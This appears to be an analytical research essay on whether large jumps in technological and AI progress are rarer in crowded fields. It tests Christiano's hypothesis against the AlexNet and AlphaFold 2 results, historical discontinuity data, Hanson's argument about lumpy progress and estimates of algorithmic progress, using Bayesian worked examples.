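One example was startups that succeed where large companies fail. A defender can say the field was uncrowded because no other company was working on the startup's particular problem. But the commenter asked why the field should be that problem rather than software as a whole, which was crowded. The Wright brothers raise the same difficulty, since few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but quite a few were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. The commenter then imagined a future AI breakthrough that relied on some new "Technology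 X". A defender could always say afterwards that few people had been working on Technology X, even though AI was crowded.

In his reply, Christiano instead restated the claim in terms of goals. If something is obviously valuable, he argued, many people will work on achieving it, "potentially including lots of different approaches". He was therefore counting everyone pursuing the goal, by whatever method. He added that he would be surprised to see an uncrowded technology suddenly overtake the best existing one on a task that people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He thought this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress.

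By that statement, a neglected approach that wins a crowded contest by a large jump counts against the hypothesis, even though few people were working on that approach. Such a win doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Christiano allowed for exceptions.

Elsewhere in the thread he guessed that, for algorithms people care about, about 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale comes from big jumps. AlexNet's step was 0.65 of the 3.65 halvings of error between 2010 and 2017, or 18%. AlphaFold 2 added 28 points to the median score, which was at least 42% of the progress, since the total rise from a largely random model's score of about 20 was at most 67 points. The AlphaFold 2 figure uses raw scores, so it isn't strictly comparable. Two contests aren't enough to disprove an estimate about all problems together, but if he is right, both shares are larger than the share for a typical problem should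 be.

Another commenter thought the boundary posed little difficulty, because progress should be jumpier in narrower fields. Suppose a field consists of four equally important tasks, and one improves by 28 points while the others don't change. The field's average rises by 28 / 4 = 7 points. In a wide enough field, most jumps in a single task would barely change the average.

The first commenter accepted this but asked how to weight the tasks. The Manhattan Project might look like a small jump when averaged over all military technology, yet its subfield had an outsized effect. If a few subfields matter far more than the rest, an average weighted by importance will still show jumps.

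The averaging argument gives a defender of the claim a second way to explain away an awkward case. They can narrow the field so that the winner seems to have few competitors, or widen it so that the jump looks small. If they can choose the field after seeing the result, they can make almost any jump fit the claim.

### A test of Christiano's answer

Christiano expected few such surprises because, in areas they care about, people invest in new approaches that are still worse than the old ones. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples.

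His picture has two curves. Suppose the old approach scores A and gains a points a year, while the new one scores B, which is lower, but gains b points a year, which is more. The new approach catches up after

t = (A − B) / (b − a)

years. If the old approach stands at 60 and gains 2 points a year, and the new one stands at 40 and gains 7, they meet after 20 / 5 = 4 years. The best score doesn't jump at that moment. It merely starts rising by 7 points a year instead of 2. In a yearly contest, the new approach can lead by at most 5 points the first time it wins, because it was still behind a year earlier.

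AlexNet doesn't fit these curves well. In the year after its win, the best convolutional network improved by 4.7 points and Tokyo's Fisher vector system by 1.8. At those rates, the networks' first winning margin should have been at most about 3 points, but AlexNet won by 9.8. Either the networks had been improving much faster before 2012, or they could have won earlier if somebody had entered a good one. The second explanation fits the records of the Toronto and Lugano groups, either of which could plausibly have won in 2011 if it had started earlier.

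Christiano's answer implies three things we can check for any surprise win: a precursor was visible, it appeared well before the jump, and rivals responded to it. He gave this answer after both contests, so their results can't confirm it as a prediction, but they can still contradict it. AlphaFold 2 needs two columns because its precursor could be either DeepMind's previous system or earlier systems that used a similar method.

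| | AlexNet | AlphaFold 2, by team | AlphaFold 2, by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Convolutional networks on road signs and small photographs | The first AlphaFold | RGN and NEMO |
| Time before the jump | 14 and 8 months | 2 years | About 2 years |
| Precursor's results | Records on both | Won CASP13 | RGN did badly at CASP13 |
| Rivals' response before the jump | None among ILSVRC entrants | Strong | Weak |

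For AlexNet, the precursors were public and impressive, but no other team in the 2012 contest acted on them. Fourteen months is not long to change methods, though it was long enough for Krizhevsky, who spent about a year adjusting his network. Part of Christiano's answer fails here, because people did not start investing before the new approach overtook the old one. A defender could reply that image recognition was still too small a field in 2012 for anyone to watch closely. This defence is reasonable and agrees with Christiano's own ranking of fields, but a defender who uses it has to give up the claim that the field was crowded.

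AlphaFold 2's rivals responded to DeepMind's first system by reproducing it and hiring computer scientists, and by 2020 the best of them had passed it. But they were improving a method that DeepMind had largely abandoned. A forecaster who ignored methods and extended DeepMind's trend would have done better. AlQuraishi's 2018 extrapolation predicted a date only one round too late.

If the systems closest to AlphaFold 2 in method gave any warning, it was misleading, because RGN's poor results were a reason to stay with the standard approach. Commenters disagreed about how to interpret a similar case, the replacement of horses by cars. Christiano thought it happened slowly, after many bad cars, so observers had plenty of warning. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, that few people invest in a new technology while it is poor, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once they do.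 End-to-end protein prediction fits the second description better.

AlphaFold 2 fits Christiano's exception for big private projects. His example was 20 person-years of work before an announcement, which DeepMind's 34 authors would have passed in about seven months if they worked full time. He thought such cases were becoming rarer, but the exception matters for forecasting because a count of public competitors can leave out the one project that is about to jump.

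Yudkowsky warned in September 2021 that people can always look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. A precursor should therefore count only if someone at the time could have recognised it. The February 2012 results on small photographs easily meet this condition, because they used nearly the same method on nearly the same kind of image. RGN doesn't meet it, because its importance became clear only after AlphaFold 2.

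### How other technologies arrived

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four regularities he noticed while studying historical cases for AI Impacts. He didn't test them systematically, and he gave a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. His sample consists mostly of technologies that people had suggested as possible discontinuities.

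His first pattern is that the first version of a technology nearly always has little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed completely after three weeks. This pattern supports Christiano's view that new approaches start out worse than old ones.

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 appear to contradict the pattern, because both were far ahead of everything else when they appeared. But whether they were "first versions" also depends on where one draws the boundary. AlexNet breaks the pattern if it was the first large convolutional network for photographs, but fits if it was a late descendant of the networks of the 1980s. A critic commenting on Korzekwa's essay made a similar point about the steam engine, which could start with Thomas Newcomen's engine in the 18th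 century or with steam-powered devices from antiquity, a choice that moves the date by well over a thousand years.

Contests such as CASP may also hide the poor first version of a technology. In a race to cross the Atlantic, an aeroplane that barely makes it still wins, so the public sees a barely adequate machine. The first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. A CASP team, by contrast, gains nothing by entering a program that scores badly, and can keep working on it in private until the next round. Korzekwa gives a somewhat similar explanation for the first nuclear weapon, his clearest exception. He argues that the scientists solved the practical problems before testing anything because the work was secret and urgent and the materials were very scarce. DeepMind had no shortage of materials, but it too could finish its work before showing it.

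The second pattern is rapid improvement after the first version. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and every six months for over 15 years after the laser arrived in 1960. ILSVRC results followed this pattern from 2012 to 2015. Predictions of single proteins could not, because AlphaFold 2 had left so little room to improve, but predictions of protein complexes improved quickly.

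Famous advances also tend to follow less famous ones, often after a long stagnation. Korzekwa found that this earlier progress was often fast enough to shrink or remove a suspected discontinuity. CASP closely fits this pattern. Progress had already sped up after a flat decade, and AlphaFold 2 looks much less sudden when compared with that recent rate. He adds that an earlier advance need not be a direct ancestor of the famous one. For example, bright flashes made with explosives came before the laser but did not lead to it. Similarly, the first AlphaFold was a better sign of DeepMind's strength than of its next method.

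His last pattern bears most directly on the dispute over what counts as the field. Experts usually disagree about which methods will work until one of them succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design was viable. Vision researchers similarly doubted neural networks, and protein researchers doubted that a structure could be produced without searching through possible shapes. If experts can't tell beforehand which approach will win, a forecaster can't be expected to limit the field to the groups using it.

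### Rules for drawing the boundary

The simplest protection is to set the field's boundary before the result is known. For a contest, this means writing down the task, the score, who counts as a competitor, how many competitors count as many, and how large a share of the spending makes one project dominant. Both of our cases are over, so the next best option is a boundary that other people drew earlier for their own reasons. CASP had a list of groups predicting tertiary structure before anyone scored AlphaFold 2. Similarly, Berg and colleagues grouped ILSVRC's methods in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result we are examining.

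Another rule is to draw the boundary where a forecaster would have drawn it at the time. Before ILSVRC 2012, somebody asking whether the error rate was about to fall sharply would have looked at recent entrants and perhaps at the wider community. A well-informed forecaster might have included convolutional networks in a list of approaches worth watching, but most of the others on the list never won anything.

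Those failures have to count too. One commenter suggested judging startups by the average return on all of them, not just the successful ones. If startups on average earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, that would count against Christiano's model, but if they earned 10%, the successes would look like ordinary rewards for taking risks.

Most neglected approaches in the two contests failed, so betting on any particular one would usually have been a mistake. At ILSVRC in 2010, six of the 11 teams each used a method that no other team used, and at least four of those six had error rates above 40%, compared with the winner's 28.2%. At CASP, RGN and the few other programs that predicted coordinates directly all lost to the standard approach.

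However, a low chance for each approach can add up to a considerable chance for the contest. If k neglected approaches each have a probability p of producing a jump in a given round, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability of at least one jump is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 2%, five such approaches give a 10% chance of a jump and twenty give 33%. In this simple model, adding competitors makes a jump more likely if each brings a new approach, but doesn't change the probability if they all join the established one. The first commenter made a related point in reply to the startup argument, that actual progress can be uneven even if it is smooth when averaged over all possible outcomes.

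The number of competitors is an incomplete guide even when we define the field properly. A forecaster would also want to know how many different approaches the competitors are trying. At CASP14, there were far fewer approaches than laboratories.

### The verdict under each boundary

| What counts as the field | AlexNet | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants in the contest | Fits: only six teams | Counts against, unless DeepMind dominated spending |
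| Everyone working on the problem | Counts against, but weakly | Counts against, with the same exception |
| Users of the winning approach | Fits: one team | Fits: one team |
| A much wider field, such as all of AI or all of biology | Fits: the jump nearly disappears | Fits: the jump nearly disappears |

Only the first two rows satisfy the rules, and the last two fit the hypothesis for reasons that have little to do with competition. In the second row, AlexNet is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because it was three to six years ahead of the trend, even though its lead over the other teams was very large.

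A forecaster in early 2012 would probably have started from the first row. Only four teams had entered ILSVRC's classification task the year before, so the hypothesis gave no strong reason to expect smooth progress. The CASP14 field was crowded by the measures in both of the first two rows, which makes AlphaFold 2 the more serious counterexample. Its main weakness as a counterexample is that DeepMind's share of the spending is uncertain.

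## Weighing two cases that were chosen because they jumped

The few-competitors hypothesis is about how often large jumps happen, so two famous ones cannot settle it. People brought ILSVRC 2012 and CASP14 into the debate because the best scores improved so sharply there, and hardly anyone outside protein research remembers CASP6, which had no comparable jump.

Suppose 50 crowded contests have each run for 16 rounds, which gives 15 steps from one round to the next, and a large jump has a 2% chance of happening at each step. We should then expect

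50 × 15 × 0.02 = 15

large jumps. Anyone looking for two striking examples would easily find them, even though most contests would never have had one. If the chance were 10%, there would be 75 to choose from, and the search would succeed just as easily. Finding two examples therefore tells us almost nothing about which rate is right. We also need to know how many steps passed without a large jump.

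### Counting the quiet rounds

ILSVRC had eight rounds, which gives seven steps from one round to the next. CASP had 16 rounds from 1994 to 2024, which gives 15 steps. If AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 were the only large jumps, they make up 2 of 22 steps, or 9%. Even if the steps were independent, a sample this small would be compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 29%.

The 9% also depends on which steps we include and what we call large:

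| Way of counting | Steps | Large jumps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, with AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 as the large jumps | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Only steps with an earlier trend and much room to improve | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Only crowded rounds (ILSVRC from 2013, all of CASP) | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| At least ten years ahead, with the 2016–2018 trend for AlphaFold 2 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| At least ten years ahead, with CASP's flat decade as the trend | 22 | at least 3 | at least 14% |

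The second row leaves out the first step of each contest, because there is no earlier progress to compare it with, and the last two steps, when scores were already close to their limits. The third row leaves out ILSVRC's first two steps, because so few teams took part, and is based on the assumption that CASP was crowded from the start.

The last two rows apply a single threshold to every step. AlexNet fails it on every scale. AlphaFold 2 passes if we compare it with the flat decade, when scores rose by perhaps half a point a year. But the first AlphaFold then passes too, at about 36 years ahead of the trend, and so does CASP12 if scores rose as much there as AlQuraishi estimated. We can't measure AlphaFold 2 against the slow trend and then treat the two rounds before it as if they had no jumps.

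The steps are not independent either. AI Impacts found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of its 38 technological trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Large steps therefore tend to come in clusters, as they did at CASP from 2016 to 2020. This makes 22 steps from two contests weaker evidence than 22 steps from 22 contests would be.

### The missing comparison with uncrowded fields

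The hypothesis is that large jumps are rarer in crowded fields than in uncrowded ones. A rate of 9% in crowded contests would support it if the rate elsewhere were 40%, but would count against it if the rate elsewhere were 3%. Neither contest provides data on uncrowded fields, apart from ILSVRC's early rounds, which had few entrants. An uncrowded contest with 22 steps would need at least nine large jumps for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test).

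AI Impacts provides an indirect comparison, because it sorted its trends by what they measure. Some measure a product feature that is good to have but isn't the main purpose of the work, such as the size of ships. Others measure something close to that purpose, such as how much cotton a person can gin in a day.

| | Product features | Product performance |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 16 | 6 |
| Discontinuities of at least 10 years | 73 | 2 |
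| Average per trend | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Discontinuities of at least 100 years | 32 | 0 |

This is roughly what Christiano's version of the hypothesis predicts, since he thought jumps depend partly on how directly people aim at the measure. In the First World War, for example, the Paris Gun produced a jump in a neglected measure, the altitude shells reached. It fired them about 25 miles up, when the previous record AI Impacts knew of was about 1 mile. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the altitude was a by-product. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

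Top-5 error and GDT_TS belong with the performance measures, because teams competed on them directly. If this pattern holds generally, large jumps in them should be rare. But the comparison between features and performance measures is loose. Several of the feature trends cover centuries, which gives them more chances to jump, and two measures of Royal Navy ships account for 17 of the 73 discontinuities. A measure can also be only a feature in a field with many competitors.

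### A worked example

Suppose a large jump in a crowded contest has the same chance at every step, either 2% or 10%. One reader thinks such jumps are very unlikely and gives the higher rate a 10% probability of being correct. Another thinks they are merely uncommon and gives it 70%. These numbers are all illustrative.

A large jump is five times as probable at the higher rate, so two of them multiply the odds in its favour by 25. A quiet step is slightly more probable at the lower rate, 98% against 90%. That is weak evidence, but there were 20 quiet steps:

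new odds = old odds × (10/2)² × (90/98)²⁰ ≈ old odds × 4.6

The quiet rounds cancel most of the effect of the two jumps. This calculation still treats the contests as if someone had drawn them at random. Suppose instead that people picked each contest because it contained at least one large jump. The existence of a jump then tells us nothing, and we can only ask how probable it was that a contest with n steps had exactly one:

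P(exactly one | at least one) = n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

where p is the chance at each step. For ILSVRC's seven steps this is 94% at the lower rate and 71% at the higher. For CASP's 15 steps it is 86% and 43%. Multiplying the two ratios gives

(71/94) × (43/86) ≈ 0.38

so the same record now favours the lower rate. If large jumps were common, contests this long should often have had more than one.

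| Evidence | Odds multiply by | Reader who thought them very unlikely | Reader who thought them merely uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% | 70% |
| The two jumps alone | 25 | 74% | 98% |
| All 22 steps, contests drawn at random | 4.6 | 34% | 91% |
| All 22 steps, contests picked for their jumps | 0.38 | 4% | 47% |

The last two columns show the probability each reader gives to the 10% rate. A reader who considers only the jumps ends up nearly convinced of that rate, whatever they thought before. The truth probably lies between the last two rows. CASP was the main contest in its field, so a careful researcher might have included it in a survey without knowing its outcome, but people brought both contests into this debate because of their outcomes.

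The example also counts ILSVRC 2012 as crowded, which is doubtful with six teams. If we use only the 20 steps from crowded rounds, with AlphaFold 2 as the single large jump, the odds multiply by

5 × (90/98)¹⁹ ≈ 1.0

and neither reader should change their mind at all, even before allowing for selection.

Gathering better evidence would be feasible. If the true rate is 10%, we would typically need about 36 steps to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 10% over 2%. If the true rate is 2%, we would need about 58 steps to reach the same odds in favour of 2%. Four contests as long as CASP would be roughly enough, but we would have to choose them by a fixed rule, such as taking every contest with at least a dozen rounds and 20 teams, and apply the same threshold for a jump to all of them.

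### Hanson's argument about lumps

Robin Hanson, who argued for gradual progress in the 2008 debate, has long disputed how much a single spectacular case should count. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that played better than its predecessors without using human knowledge of the game, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy, meaning it comes in a few large pieces. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one big gain shouldn't much change anyone's view of how the sizes of gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change our view of earthquakes. He argued that research clearly finds that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements.

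The analogy works best for someone who already has a long record. Seismologists have measured many earthquakes and expect a huge one now and then. Someone who had seen only 20 small earthquakes, and thought large ones practically impossible, should change their mind a good deal after the first large one. The two readers in the worked example differ in the same way. The jumps alone move the reader who thought jumps were merely uncommon from 70% to 98%, but they reverse the other reader's opinion.

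Hanson added that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 hardly qualify, since they came eight years apart in different fields, with many unremarkable contest results in between. The two versions of AlphaFold come closer because they made large gains in successive rounds of CASP. But the same team built both, so whatever made DeepMind unusual in 2018 probably explains much of its 2020 result too.

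He also proposed a test that doesn't depend on famous cases. If research in one field is lumpier than in others, its citations should be concentrated on fewer papers. Most disciplines have almost the same distribution of citations once we divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year, and he expected machine learning to be no exception. But he conceded that the test could miss a difference in lumpiness, because citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its size. The best paper of the year would then collect about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next or ten times better.

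Another weakness of the test is that a field can have discoveries of fairly even size and still produce a sudden jump in its scores. A comment below his post gives the atomic bomb as an example. Many small improvements went into the bomb, and none of them alone raised the maximum yield of a nuclear device above zero, but together they raised it to the equivalent of 22 kilotons of TNT. AlphaFold 2 likewise owed its lead to many parts that DeepMind combined before showing the result.

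### Other long records

Computer chess has one of the longest series of results. The AI Impacts data covers about 34 yearly steps and contains no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. Even a record this long cannot show that large jumps are very rare. If the chance of one were 8% a year, 34 years in a row without one would still happen about 6% of the time.

Katja Grace's broader 2013 survey covered several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations, software that finds the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers, and software that looks for ways to make a logical formula true. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year. Grace warned that the survey probably overstates the usual speed of progress,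 because people notice and measure the problems that are advancing fast. That selection should, if anything, also favor sudden gains, which makes the smooth curves more convincing.

Progress in Go stopped being smooth within a few years of the survey, when AlphaGo and its successors appeared. They would have badly surprised anyone who judged Go by its record up to 2013. But a forecaster could have checked at the time how little money had gone into Go, which was Christiano's explanation for the jump. The survey measured how steady progress was in each field but not how many people worked in it, so it can't show whether crowding made progress smooth in the other fields.

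Leads at the frontier of AI are now short. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, found that the record had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point lead was equal to about 4.3 months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues note that the score was above the earlier trend but is only one data point. About a week after its release, the model roughly shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes them as the two models at the top of the index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had listed five models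 between 166 and 169. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead lasted just over three months. The few-competitors hypothesis predicts that leads will shorten as more serious competitors arrive, but short leads are evidence about winning margins, and the best score can still rise quickly when several companies are raising it.

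### Large ideas with gradual effects

Progress can depend heavily on a few ideas without producing equally sudden results, as it has in language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of improvements in training between 2012 and 2023. They measured each improvement by how many times less computation a model needs to reach the same performance.

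Most changes to a single component of a small transformer, such as the function its neurons use or the procedure for adjusting its weights, made less than a twofold difference to the computation needed. Going from an older design, the LSTM, to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements reduced the computation needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly overlapped.

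The switch from LSTMs to transformers behaved differently, because its advantage grew with the amount of computation. The modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extended to the budgets of 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. At the budgets of 2023, even an early type of transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better balance between the size of models and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7. The estimated total for the period was 3,360, so on a logarithmic scale the transformer's share was

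log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 72%

and the two changes together made up 88%.

An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues put the total at 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even if that factor came entirely from small improvements, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the progress. A more serious weakness is that the experiments used networks with fewer than 30 million weights, so the results for 2023 extrapolate far beyond that size. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. Gundlach and colleagues mostly leave out improvements in training data, which Patel and Han argued in September 2026 were the main source of progress in this kind of training.

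On these figures, the sources of progress were much lumpier than Hanson expected. But most of the transformer's 352-fold gain came after 2017, as developers trained larger models and the computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also accepts that better algorithms have mostly helped at large scales. In the extreme case it considers, a sudden leap in algorithm quality has a limited effect until there is enough computing power to use the better algorithms. One large discovery can therefore produce years of fairly steady gains.

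We can still compare the transformer's immediate effect with AlexNet's. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer, out of a 22,000-fold total over 11 years. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 41% of the total, or 4.5 years of average progress. If we leave the transformer out of the average, it was worth 7.6 years. Either figure is in the same range as AlexNet's three to six years, although the transformer's gain was in computing efficiency and AlexNet's was in contest scores. Christiano ranked language modelling in 2016 as less crowded than computer vision in 2014, so a gain of this size there fits his view reasonably well.

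Ideas that work best at large scale also weaken his argument that people in a crowded field notice a promising approach before it overtakes the established one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and that some might even make small models worse. Adding more small groups to a field would then do little to reveal the idea early, because only a group with a large computing budget could find out how good it was.
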